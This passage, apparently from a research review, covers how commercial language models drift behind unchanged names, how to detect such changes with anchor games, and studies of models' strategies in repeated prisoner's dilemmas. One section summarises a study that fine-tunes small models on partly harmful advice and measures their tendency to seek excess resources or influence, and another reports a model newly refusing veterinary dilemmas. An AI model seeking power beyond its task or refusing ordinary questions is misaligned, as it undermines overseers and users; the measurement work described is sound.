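| Source of change | What the researcher can see | What the researcher can control |
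|---|---|---|
| A successor model with a new name | The new name | Can keep using the old model until the provider withdraws it |
| A name that now points to a newer snapshot | Only what the provider announces | Can ask for a dated snapshot, if there is one |
| A different serving or reasoning policy behind the same snapshot | Only its effects on the replies | Almost nothing |
| Ordinary sampling variation | The spread between same-day repeats | The number of replies and sometimes the temperature |

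*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study of fairness audits, uses "product drift" for the replacement or removal of the model behind a name, and "version drift" for changes in how a provider delivers the same model, such as new safety filters or default settings. An estimate made before product drift no longer describes the model behind the name. Version drift leaves the weights unchanged, but the service may still play differently.

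In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered versioned names, but only five documented a name that users can rely on to stay with one snapshot, and only two published which snapshot each general name currently stands for. DeepSeek has offered the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 while moving it through several versions of the model. Setting the temperature to zero or fixing a random seed only reduces variation within a snapshot, so it doesn't prevent differences caused by a change of snapshot.

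### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In the best-known comparison of snapshots, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same tasks at a temperature of 0.1. One task was to answer 1,506 opinion-poll questions. GPT-4 answered 97.6 per cent of them in March and 22.1 per cent in June. GPT-3.5 answered nearly all of them both times, but 27 per cent of its answers changed.

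Chen and colleagues also ran each GPT-3.5 snapshot twice. The March snapshot gave different answers in its two runs on 2.8 per cent of questions, and the June snapshot on 7.0 per cent. The expected disagreement between two snapshots is the average of these two rates, plus an amount that depends on how much their answer probabilities differ. Sampling variation therefore accounts for about 5 of the 27 percentage points of disagreement between the snapshots, and the other 22 come from a real change.

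A change in format can look like a change in ability. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as submitted fell from 52 per cent in March to 10 per cent in June, mainly because the June snapshot put formatting marks around the code. With the marks removed, the June snapshot solved 70 per cent of the problems, compared with 52 per cent in March. In a game study, a parser that records unreadable replies as defections could make the same formatting change look like a fall in cooperation.

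### Changes behind an unchanged name

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, had a language model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas and graded chatbots' responses over 20 turns. They tested ChatGPT-5 through the API twice, two months apart, under the same name, "gpt-5-chat-latest". In the second test, the balance reversed between harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, and helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. As "latest" implies, the name may move to a new snapshot, but an outsider can't tell whether it did or whether OpenAI changed something around the old one. The main experiment had only 14 conversations per condition, so the size of the reversal is uncertain.

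ChatGPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often on the ChatGPT website as through the programming interface, although OpenAI presents the model as the same in both places in its documentation.

Using a fixed snapshot doesn't prevent every change. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) put 20 moral dilemmas to ten commercial models and compared Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies in June and August 2026. The model's name stayed the same, and Anthropic states in its documentation that it doesn't update the weights or configuration behind an existing name.

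| Measure | June | August |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of an option's position, reasoning off | −0.176 | −0.091 |
| Effect of asking "oppose" instead of "approve", reasoning off | −0.273 | −0.273 |
| Length of reasoning at the low-effort setting | 279 characters | 0 |
| Two dilemmas about veterinary care | Answered | Refused |

The position effect halved in a comparison of only 11 matched groups of questions, although it also fell by 41 to 48 per cent in two larger comparisons. The exact match in the second row must be partly luck. Huang couldn't identify the cause. The new reasoning policy can't explain the position effect, which was measured in replies with reasoning off. Anthropic warns in its documentation that changes to routing, safety filters and sampling can cause "minor differences".

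A researcher who tracked only the measure in the second row would have concluded that nothing had changed. In a game study, a change like the one in the first row could alter an estimate even if the model's preferences stayed the same. For example, a weaker position bias would raise the λ estimated from pooled, counterbalanced choices.

Huang also resent the same prompts after a few days or weeks. Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8 per cent of the time, Haiku 4.5 97.5 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Luna only 85.6 per cent, but Luna's average judgement hardly changed. Comparing replies one by one is therefore a poor test of whether a model has changed. Even an unchanged model that cooperates with a probability of 0.6 in every game will make different choices in two runs of the same game 48 per cent of the time.

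### How small a change can a test detect?

None of these studies reports the smallest change it could have detected. Kaplan (2026) measured this in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* by changing two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, by known amounts. Kaplan trained them further on 6,000 answers to medical questions, making a chosen share of the answers subtly harmful. The main test consisted of 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether the model would seek more resources or influence than its task required. A separate language model classified the replies.

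The first step was a null test, in which each of 40 combinations of model and settings answered every question twice. The two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

Kaplan defines the smallest detectable change as the one the test would find 80 per cent of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. It was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and between 6.5 and 11 points for Llama and for Qwen with reasoning off. The test was more sensitive with reasoning on because Qwen then gave the acceptable answer about 95 per cent of the time, and a share close to 100 per cent varies less between samples. However, that share could rise by only about 5 points.

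The most surprising result was how much reasoning reduced the effect of harmful training. After training in which 75 per cent of the answers were harmful, Qwen with reasoning on gave acceptable answers 1.2 percentage points less often than a version trained only on correct advice, which is well within the noise. With reasoning off, the same weights were 30 points worse. Even 256 tokens of reasoning removed about four fifths of the effect.

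Together with the change in Sonnet's reasoning policy, this suggests that a provider could expose a tendency already in the weights just by shortening the reasoning. Tests should therefore cover both modes if the interface allows it. However, Kaplan didn't test commercial models or providers' own updates, and larger models may behave differently.

### Rerunning anchor games

A researcher can do something similar with anchor games, a small set of games chosen before the study and rerun on every collection date. Because some measures can change while others don't, the set should cover several kinds of behaviour:

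| Anchor game | What a change would suggest |
|---|---|
| A choice between two identical options | A different position or label bias |
| A game in which one move is better for both players, whatever the other does | A problem with comprehension or parsing |
| A one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs near the model's point of indifference | Different concern for the other player, or different expectations |
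| Ten rounds against the partner that defects in rounds 3 and 8 | A different response to defection |
| A choice between (10, 0) and an equal split near the point of indifference | A different β |

The prompts must be identical on every date. When Nicholson replaced a few words with synonyms, GPT-4o-mini produced more than twice as many different texts at temperature zero. The software that sends the prompts must also stay the same, because it can add text of its own. By default, the Claude command-line program that Huang examined added a system prompt of 17,766 characters and descriptions of 30 tools.

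On each date, the researcher runs the whole set twice, in separate batches and in random order. Random order matters because a model may change during collection. Thirteen of Huang's 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting took a week or more to collect, mostly one question format at a time, so a difference between formats could come from the format itself or from a change in the model during that period.

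The number of games depends on the smallest change worth detecting. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in cooperation from 60 to 50 per cent, with a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the researcher needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 384

independent games per date. A slightly more exact formula gives about 390. Detecting a fall from 60 to 55 per cent takes about four times as many.

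Suppose the researcher splits each date's 390 games into two batches of 195. The batches show 62 and 58 per cent cooperation on the first date, and 52 and 48 per cent on the second. Sampling alone would typically produce a gap of about 5 points between same-day batches, so the 4-point gaps are unremarkable. Cooperation fell by 10 points between the dates, which is 2.8 times the standard error of about 3.5 points. Chance would produce a change that large only about once in 200 comparisons. If the same-day batches had differed by 15 points, the researcher would have to find out why before comparing the dates.

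Clustering increases the number of games required. With new prompt variants on each date, 10 games per variant and a correlation of 0.5 between games with the same variant, the design effect is 5.5, and the researcher needs about 2,100 games per date. Reusing the same variants takes far fewer games, because the stable differences between them cancel out. But some variants may change more than others. Suppose 32 variants have 12 games each, and cooperation falls by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points across variants. The standard error is then about 5 points, and the chance of detecting the fall is about 50 per cent, compared with 80 per cent if every variant changed equally. Using 64 variants with 12 games each brings it back to 80 per cent. The researcher can still use the smaller standard error, which ignores differences in how much the variants change, to show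 that the model changed on these particular prompts.

Testing five anchor games every month for a year gives 60 comparisons, and at the 5 per cent level about three of them will be false alarms. Requiring a second significant result the next day reduces the chance of a false alarm in any one comparison to about one in 400, but also misses more real changes. A result that isn't significant doesn't show that the model stayed the same. If cooperation falls by 3 points and the interval runs from a fall of 10 to a rise of 4, the researcher should report that interval.

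It also helps to run the anchor games on an open model stored on the researcher's own machine. If that model's results change too, the likely cause is the researcher's software. Kaplan similarly ran the unmodified models in every session as a control. Kaplan's readings varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so even fixed weights don't guarantee identical results.

Once a change is confirmed, the researcher should analyse the data from before and after it separately.

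### When a provider withdraws the model

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, point out that the two GPT-3.5 snapshots in the 2023 comparison are no longer available, so nobody can repeat that work. Testing several snapshots, as Phelps and Russell did with three, shows whether a result holds across versions, but it doesn't keep any of them available. What researchers can still do depends on what they saved:

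| What survives | What it still allows | What it can't provide |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Correcting the parser or fitting a new list of strategies | Moves after histories that never occurred |
| Token probabilities | Calculating one-token choices at any temperature | Choices with new payoffs or wording |
| Code and prompts | Running the same study on another model | A check of the original result |

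When a provider announces that it will withdraw a model, the researcher should first collect that model's play after rare histories, which the existing transcripts are least likely to contain. Running the old model and its successor on the same days also lets the researcher separate differences between the models from any changes over time.

### The case for open weights

Michaelov and colleagues argue that, in practice, researchers need open weights to measure and compare language models reliably. A researcher can keep an exact copy of an open model, run it without hidden prompts or filters, and read its full token probabilities. With a commercial service, the researcher can't tell how much of the behaviour comes from the language model and how much from other components. Closed models can still show that a behaviour is possible. In Akata and colleagues' games, for example, GPT-4 did not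 return to cooperating after the other player defected once, which shows that a language model can play this way even if nobody can repeat the experiment.

Researchers who study a model with open weights need to keep their own copy, because the developer may update the files or remove them from the internet. The replies can also depend on the hardware, software versions and compression used to run the model.

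A more serious limit is that estimates from an open model may not apply to commercial products such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which hundreds of millions of people use. To predict how a commercial agent will behave, researchers have to test the whole service, including its filters and hidden prompts, and repeat the tests for as long as people rely on the predictions. For such predictions, it matters less which component produces the behaviour. Open models are the better choice for developing and checking methods.

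### What to report

- The exact model name, the company that served it, and whether the name refers to a fixed snapshot
- The dates on which the researcher collected each condition, and the order of the prompts
- The route to the model (programming interface, website or command-line program) and any text the software added
- The temperature, top-p and requested reasoning effort, along with the number of reasoning tokens the model actually used (at low effort, Sonnet 4.6 used none in 96.5 per cent of Huang's calls)
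- For an open model, the source and date of the download, the compression, the hardware and the software versions
- The rates of refusals and invalid replies on each date
- The anchor results for each date, the differences between same-day batches, and the smallest change the test could detect
- Where other researchers can find the prompts, code, raw transcripts and any token probabilities

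## Strategies found in recent models

In 2023, Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 was as unforgiving as GRIM. In a review of that work, Pal and colleagues note that GPT-4 behaved the same way when the moves had other names or the payoffs were in dollars. But warning GPT-4 that the other player could make mistakes made it willing to resume cooperation. Telling it that the game had a chance of ending after each round, however small, made it defect from the start.

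### Five models and five questions

The models that Pal and colleagues tested for their January 2026 paper are more varied. They asked five models each of the five memory-one questions fifty times, with the usual payoffs. The prompt gave the length of the game only as "several rounds". The table shows the percentage of cooperative answers, with the model's own last move first in each pair of letters.

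| Model | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Nearest named strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | Forgiver |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 54 | 100 | Between Forgiver and WSLS |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82 | 100 | 0 | 2 | 42 | Between WSLS and GRIM |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | GRIM |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 100 | 26 | 98 | 56 | Generous TFT |

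All five models keep cooperating after mutual cooperation, and all but Llama always defect after a round in which only the opponent defected. They differ mainly in what they do after defecting themselves. Claude cooperates in the next round, whereas GPT-4o never does. The paper labels Gemini's strategy as approximately WSLS, but Gemini cooperates 42 per cent of the time after mutual defection, which is slightly closer to GRIM's zero than to WSLS's 100 per cent.

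The researchers set the temperature to zero for every model except GPT-5, which reasoned at high effort with a fixed random seed, so the intermediate percentages should be interpreted with care. Llama answered with a single letter and no reasoning, so its 26 and 56 per cent probably come from near-ties between the scores of the two letters, where rounding can change which letter scores higher. If so, Llama would cooperate about half the time in both situations at τ = 1, and would look more forgiving than it does here. Gemini and GPT-5 reason before they answer, so their variation may come from the reasoning.

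### Which of the strategies are equilibria

A strategy is a Nash equilibrium if no opponent can earn more against it than a copy of it would. All five strategies are Nash equilibria in a game that never ends, but only those of GPT-4o and Llama still are when the game has a 1 per cent chance of ending after each round.

Claude's Forgiver fails because an opponent that always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in the second, when Forgiver retaliates. Forgiver then cooperates again, since the last round was mutual defection, so the opponent's payoffs keep alternating between 5 and 1. They average 3, the same as steady cooperation earns, but the larger payoff comes first, so any chance of the game ending favours the defector. The defector's expected total is (5 + δ)/(1 − δ²), and a cooperator's is 3/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.99, that is about 301 points against 300. At δ = 0.5, it is 7.33 against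 6, and Forgiver itself earns only 0.67. GPT-5 has the same weakness, because it also cooperates after every round of mutual defection.

The researchers also ran simulated tournaments among the five strategies, and Claude's won 12 of 15. This isn't strong evidence for Forgiver. In the tournament based on the table above, none of the five strategies always defects, so none exploits Forgiver's weakness, and nearly every pair settles into mutual cooperation. GPT-5's strategy beat Claude's in that tournament by 0.0001 points per round, summed over five opponents.

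### How one sentence changes the strategy

Pal and colleagues repeated the five questions with a single sentence added to the prompt. They tried nine sentences, and these five show the range:

| Added sentence | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Maximize your own number of points." | ALLD | Near ALLD | Near WSLS | Near ALLD | GRIM |
| "Think about winning." | ALLD | ALLD | Near GRIM | Near ALLD | GRIM |
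| "Play like a pro." | Near WSLS | Near GRIM | Near WSLS | Near GRIM | GRIM |
| "Think about fair outcomes." | Forgiver | Near Forgiver | Near Forgiver | Near ALLC | Near Forgiver |
| "Be a saint." | ALLC | ALLC | ALLC | ALLC | Near Forgiver |

Of the other four instructions, the one to exploit the other agent moved all five models to ALLD or close to it. The one to get more points than the other agent had the same effect on every model except Llama, which played close to GRIM. Under the two instructions to get points without exploitation, or with some thought for the other agent's welfare, the models played Forgiver, ALLC or something close to one of them.

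The first sentence in the table adds almost no information, since the prompt already stated that the models' reward was their total points. Yet with it, Claude went from opening with cooperation in all fifty replies to never cooperating in any situation. This change didn't serve the stated goal. In a simulated tournament among the five strategies that the sentence produced, Claude averaged 1.36 points per round, while Llama, which played GRIM, averaged 1.79.

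The instruction "Play like a pro" states no goal, but it changed Claude's strategy from Forgiver to nearly WSLS and Llama's from generous TFT to GRIM. Telling Llama that the game ends with probability 0.01 after each round also moved it to GRIM. Strategy therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, so a report that "Claude plays Forgiver" is incomplete without the prompt.

The amount of history in the prompt also affects Claude's choices. Claude cooperated in all fifty replies when the prompt described only a round in which it had exploited a cooperator, but defected in all fifty when the prompt also described the round before that, in which both players had cooperated. In a real match the model usually sees the whole history, so its answers to one-round questions may not predict its play well.

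Changing the payoffs had more orderly effects for some models. Mutual cooperation gave each player 10 points, mutual defection gave each *x*, and a lone defector got 10 + *x* while the cooperator got nothing. A higher *x* makes defection more tempting. As *x* rose from 0 to 9, Gemini's opening cooperation fell from 100 to 10 per cent, and GPT-5's cooperation after exploiting an opponent fell from 100 to 22 per cent. GPT-4o moved from WSLS to GRIM. Llama's willingness to forgive rose and fell without a pattern. Claude played Forgiver at every value, so when *x* is above 5, an opponent would score more by always defecting against it than by cooperating. At *x* = 9, that opponent would average 14 points per round and Claude 4.5.

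### Twenty-five models in ten games

The April 2026 paper *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* tested 25 models from seven developers in actual matches across 38 games, at temperature 1. The models differed moderately in coordination games, with rates from 62 to 85 per cent, and far more in cooperation, with rates from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

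The cooperation rate pools ten games. Four are versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three are public goods games. The other three include one in which players decide whether to go to a bar that may be crowded, and it isn't obvious which choice is cooperative.

The study also reports how often each model cooperated after its opponent cooperated and after its opponent defected. The table gives these rates, in per cent, for seven models, along with how often each model cooperated in the last of ten rounds.

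| Model | All rounds | After opponent cooperated | After opponent defected | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 88.7 | 8.8 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7 | 62.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3 | 12.5 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

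Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano, the two extremes, differ in how often they cooperated partly because they faced different opponents. Sixteen mostly cheaper models, including Nano, played one another, themselves and scripted strategies, with five matches per pairing. The nine frontier models, including Opus, played only scripted strategies, with one match each. After the first round, Opus was responding to cooperation in 72 per cent of its decisions, and Nano in 31 per cent. If Opus had faced the same mix of previous moves as Nano and kept its own rates of cooperation conditional on the previous round, it would have cooperated about 32 per cent of the time after the first round. But this calculation overcorrects for the difference in opponents, because a model that always defects provokes some of the defections it meets. The conditional rates are a better comparison, and they still differ greatly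 between the two models.

The study describes Claude's frontier models as close to TFT and the Gemini 3 models as close to GRIM, because Claude cooperated slightly more often after an opponent's defection. This evidence can't distinguish the two strategies, which differ only once the opponent returns to cooperation. The study's cooperation rate for rounds after an opponent cooperated combines rounds after such a return with rounds after unbroken cooperation. Gemini 3 Pro's lower rate in these rounds is also partly due to its defection in the final round of every game, and excluding that round would raise the rate from 77.5 per cent to roughly 87.

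Llama 3.3 70B, which looked like a generous reciprocator in the one-round questions, cooperated in these matches 14.3 per cent of the time after cooperation and 22.2 per cent after defection. The two experiments differ in temperature, games, opponents and the amount of history, and any of these could explain the discrepancy. The labels could also explain it, because Pal and colleagues always called the cooperative move L and listed it first, while the 25-model study randomised its labels. Llama chose L in all fifty replies even in a one-shot game, so some of its apparent generosity may be a habit of choosing that option, though it did choose R in other situations.

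### What models do in a known last round

The 25-model study told models the number of rounds in its prompts, which gives a selfish player a reason to defect at the end. It found three patterns. GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash rarely cooperated in any round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in at least 54 per cent of matches in each of the first nine rounds, but in none in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 still cooperated in 56 to 59 per cent of last rounds, whereas people typically do so in 10 to 20 per cent.

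The study suggests that these Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, but adds that they may simply not apply backward induction. The second explanation deserves more weight than the study gives it. Opus 4.6 cooperated about as often in the tenth and last round (56.9 per cent) as in the ninth (55.6 per cent). Either a model that valued cooperation for its own sake or one that ignored the round number would do this. Distinguishing the two would require a one-shot game in which the prompt guarantees that the opponent will cooperate.

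Pal and colleagues ran a smaller version of the same test, with one ten-round match for each pairing of their five models. When the prompt gave the length as "at least 10 rounds", every model cooperated throughout. When it gave the length as exactly ten, GPT-5 defected in the last round of every match, and the other four models still never defected. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o had defected in all fifty replies when the prompt described a one-shot game. A known last round has the same payoffs as a one-shot game, so something else in the prompt must have kept these two models cooperating, probably the record of nine rounds of mutual cooperation. Both a player that feels bound to repay its opponent and one that just continues a pattern would cooperate after such a record.

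### Developers and generations

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* concludes that the developer is the best predictor of how much a model cooperates. The association is moderate. Among the 20 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the developer accounts for about 36 per cent of the variance in the reported cooperation rates, and the rest is variation among models from the same developer.

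The two designs also give different results for Anthropic's models. Among the frontier models, which all faced scripted opponents, Anthropic's four cooperated 69.0 to 71.5 per cent of the time, OpenAI's three 23.0 to 53.7 per cent, and Google's two 35.7 and 56.2 per cent. Among the cheaper models, Anthropic's two cooperated 39 to 40 per cent of the time, well inside the ranges for OpenAI (1.5 to 50.3) and Google (8.3 to 56.8). The evidence that Anthropic's models cooperate more therefore comes from four closely related models.

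The study's design also can't show which of a developer's choices matters, because models from one company share training text, post-training methods and serving software, and the study did not vary these separately. It proposes Anthropic's training method as a cause but acknowledges that observational data can't establish causation.

Cooperation moved in opposite directions across generations at OpenAI and Google:

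| Family | Earlier | Later | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Mini | GPT-4o Mini, 50.3% | GPT-4.1 Mini, 38.5% | GPT-5 Mini, 6.3% |
| OpenAI Nano | | GPT-4.1 Nano, 15.1% | GPT-5 Nano, 1.5% |
| OpenAI full-size | GPT-4.1, 53.7% | GPT-5.3, 23.0% | GPT-5.4, 48.4% |
| Google Flash | Gemini 2.0, 8.3% | Gemini 2.5, 28.5% | Gemini 3, 56.8% |
| Google Pro | | Gemini 3, 56.2% | Gemini 3.1, 35.7% |

Both trends hold for the small models but not for the larger ones. GPT-5.4 regained most of the cooperation that OpenAI's models had lost, while cooperation fell with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The study's headline 33-fold fall for OpenAI compares a Mini model with a Nano model. From GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, cooperation fell by a factor of eight and defection roughly doubled, which is still a large change for anyone replacing one with the other in an agent.

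### Do models respond to the chance of another round?

People cooperate more when a game is more likely to continue. Researchers disagree about whether language models do.

In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2024) had two copies of GPT-3.5 play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with different continuation probabilities (δ) and different rewards for mutual cooperation. The model cooperated about 75 to 80 per cent of the time regardless of these values. In their human comparison data, cooperation rose from about 21 to about 60 per cent when δ increased from 0.5 to 0.75 with the middle reward. Using SFEM, they found that GPT-3.5 mainly played ALLC, TFT, GRIM and WSLS, though these four strategies are hard to distinguish with SFEM when the copies cooperate this often.

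*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that models are *too* sensitive to the future. The study repeated a 2005 human experiment with six models. Some prompts gave a fixed number of rounds, and others gave a probability that the game would continue. The table shows cooperation in per cent. The last two columns are simple averages of the individual models' rates.

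| Prompt | People | All six models | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 | Other four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one round | 10 | 16 | 31 | 9 |
| Continues with δ = 0 | 9 | 33 | 81 | 9 |
| Continues with δ = 0.5 | 27 | 38 | 83 | 20 |
| Continues with δ = 0.75 | 38 | 38 | 82 | 14 |

The first two rows describe the same game, because a game that continues with probability zero lasts one round. People treated them alike. The models cooperated twice as often under the second description, which Zheng and colleagues call exaggerated sensitivity. The incentives didn't change, so the difference is a response to wording, and nearly all of it comes from the two Claude models.

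The models hardly responded when the probability itself rose. With these payoffs, cooperating against a GRIM player is worthwhile only if δ is at least 0.54, so a selfish player has a reason to behave differently at 0.5 and 0.75. People's cooperation rose by 10 percentage points, while no model's rose by as much as one point. The two studies agree on this question.

Pal and colleagues added a sentence giving the chance that the game would end after each round, and raised that chance from 0.01 to 0.5, with mixed results. Claude played Forgiver throughout and Llama played GRIM. GPT-5 became less forgiving, with its cooperation falling from 86 to 18 per cent after it exploited an opponent and from 100 to 64 per cent after mutual defection. Gemini's opening cooperation fell from 98 per cent to 46 per cent according to one table in the paper, and to 20 per cent according to another. The tables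 also disagree about GPT-4o, so its response is unclear. Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments also suggest that Gemini takes the length of the game into account.

Part of the disagreement therefore comes from differences between models. GPT-3.5 and several Claude models ignored the size of the probability, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. Another part comes from the prompts. The jump between "one round" and "δ = 0" is purely an effect of wording, and wording may also explain GPT-4's switch to permanent defection in Akata and colleagues' work.

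A model's cooperation rate can hide its response to the stopping probability. At every stopping probability, GPT-5 cooperated in the first round at least 98 per cent of the time and always cooperated again after mutual cooperation. Two copies of GPT-5 would therefore cooperate almost constantly at both δ = 0.99 and δ = 0.5. A researcher who measured only their cooperation rate would conclude that GPT-5 ignores the probability, because it responds to the probability only after a defection. The cooperation rate may have hidden a similar response in GPT-3.5, although GPT-3.5's rate was far enough from 100 per cent that some of the response should have shown.

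A model that keeps the same strategy when δ changes isn't always making a mistake. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, GRIM is an equilibrium whenever δ is at least 0.5, which covers every value in the experiment, so Llama's GRIM strategy didn't need to change. Claude's Forgiver, however, became easier to exploit as the game got shorter. GPT-5 and Gemini adjusted in the expected direction, but their strategies weren't equilibria at any of the four values.

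A better test would give one model the same sentence each time, changing only the value of δ from 0 to 0.99, and would add a prompt stating that the game lasts a single round. Scripted partners that defect would show whether the model's forgiveness changes with δ. Counterbalancing the action labels would rule out a habit of choosing L as an explanation for the results.

### Estimates by model and condition

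This section has no estimates for models released in the second half of 2026. Foster's matching pennies experiment and the preference estimates of Abels and colleagues include newer models, but neither identifies a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation differed by 25 percentage points between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, so a new test is needed before applying the estimates below to a model's successor. Dates in this section are those of the studies.

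| Model | Date | Method | Strategy | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | Ten-round matches | Like GRIM | No mention of mistakes or of a chance of ending |
| GPT-3.5 | May 2024 | SFEM on matches between copies | ALLC, TFT, GRIM and WSLS | All continuation probabilities |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2026 | One-round questions | Forgiver | No added sentence |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2026 | One-round questions | ALLD | "Maximize your own number of points." |
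| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2026 | One-round questions | Between WSLS and GRIM | No added sentence |
| GPT-4o | January 2026 | One-round questions | GRIM | No added sentence |
| GPT-5 | January 2026 | One-round questions | Between Forgiver and WSLS | No added sentence |
| Llama 3.3 70B | January 2026 | One-round questions | Generous TFT | No added sentence |
| Llama 3.3 70B | January 2026 | One-round questions | GRIM | Stated chance of ending |
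| Llama 3.3 70B | April 2026 | Rates in matches | None of the named strategies | Ten games, mixed opponents |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | Rates in matches | TFT or GRIM, including the last round | Ten games, scripted opponents |
| Gemini 3 Pro | April 2026 | Rates in matches | TFT or GRIM, then defection in the last round | Ten games, scripted opponents |
| GPT-5 Nano | April 2026 | Rates in matches | Near ALLD | Ten games, mixed opponents |

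## How post-training changes the estimates

Many chat models cooperate more than people do. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56 per cent of rounds when they kept the same partner and 28.5 per cent when their partners kept changing. Most of the models exceeded both rates, and Qwen cooperated in every round. The extra cooperation could come from the pretraining text or from post-training, which rewards answers that people approve of.

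The differences between developers in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* could come from pretraining or post-training, because developers differ in both. A better comparison uses checkpoints, which are saved copies of one model at different points in its training. A base model and its post-trained successor share the same pretraining, so if they play differently under the same prompts, something the developer did after pretraining caused the difference. Researchers can make this comparison only with open models, because companies rarely release the base versions of their commercial ones.

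### Seven open models before and after post-training

*COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three checkpoints from each of seven open model lineages, with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. The first was the base model, the second had learned from demonstrations of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), and the third had also learned from people's preferences between answers or from rewards.

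Copies of each checkpoint played 200 rounds against one another in seven social dilemmas, with 84 sets of payoffs in all. The games included a public goods game, a three-player prisoner's dilemma about donations, and a volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone benefits if at least one player gives up some of their payoff. The prompt stated a 99 per cent chance of another round and showed either the last two rounds or the last forty. The models wrote a rationale before each choice.

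The table shows how much cooperation changed, in percentage points, when the prompt included forty rounds instead of two. It averages over the six games with two options per player and leaves out the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each claim a sum and the lower claimant gets a bonus.

| Lineage | Base | After demonstrations | After preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | +1.7 | −13.5 | −8.9 |
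| SmolLM2 | 0.0 | −16.1 | −18.1 |
| DeepSeekMath | +0.9 | −5.6 | −9.7 |
| InternLM2 | −7.6 | −2.3 | −2.8 |
| Nemotron (from Qwen3) | −6.0 | −10.9 | −19.7 |
| Tülu 3 (from Llama 3.1) | +1.4 | −6.0 | −12.9 |
| Zephyr (from Mistral) | +1.3 | −2.4 | −4.4 |
| Average | −1.2 | −8.1 | −10.9 |

Liu and colleagues call this loss of cooperation the "memory curse" and conclude that post-training amplifies it. With the seven lineages as the sample, cooperation fell 6.9 points more after training on demonstrations than in the base model (95 per cent interval 0.2 to 13.7), and 9.8 points more after training on preferences or rewards (2.9 to 16.7). Most of the change therefore happened before any training on preferences or rewards, and the further fall of 2.8 points between the two post-trained stages could be due to chance. InternLM2 was the exception. Its base model lost the most cooperation of the seven,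 and its later checkpoints lost less.

These figures are hard to interpret as changes in strategy because, in self-play, replacing the checkpoint also replaces its partners, so the model responds to a different history of moves. Suppose two copies of a model each cooperate with probability 0.95 after the other cooperates and 0.10 after the other defects. In the long run, each cooperates in 67 per cent of rounds. If the first probability drops to 0.90, the long-run rate drops by 17 points, to 50 per cent. With a scripted partner that always cooperates, the rate would drop by only 5 points, which matches the change in the strategy.

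Liu and colleagues removed this feedback in a separate test, in which they showed the post-trained checkpoints either identical records of public goods games or no record. With a 99 per cent chance of another round, showing the record lowered contributions by 16 points after demonstration training and by 22 after preference or reward training. When the models were told that the round was the last, it lowered them by 16 and 12 points. So records reduce cooperation even without feedback, although part of the effect could come from the longer prompt. They didn't test the base models, so they couldn't confirm that post-training strengthens the effect.

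### Base models that always cooperate

With forty rounds visible, both kinds of post-trained checkpoint cooperated less than the base models on average in all six games. The average hides large differences between lineages, as the contribution rates in the public goods game show (in per cent, averaged over payoffs):

| Lineage | Base | After demonstrations | After preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
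| OLMo 3 | 10 | 7 | 13 |
| SmolLM2 | 100 | 38 | 36 |
| DeepSeekMath | 99 | 36 | 4 |
| InternLM2 | 37 | 39 | 46 |
| Nemotron | 16 | 53 | 41 |
| Tülu 3 | 98 | 38 | 30 |
| Zephyr | 48 | 54 | 89 |
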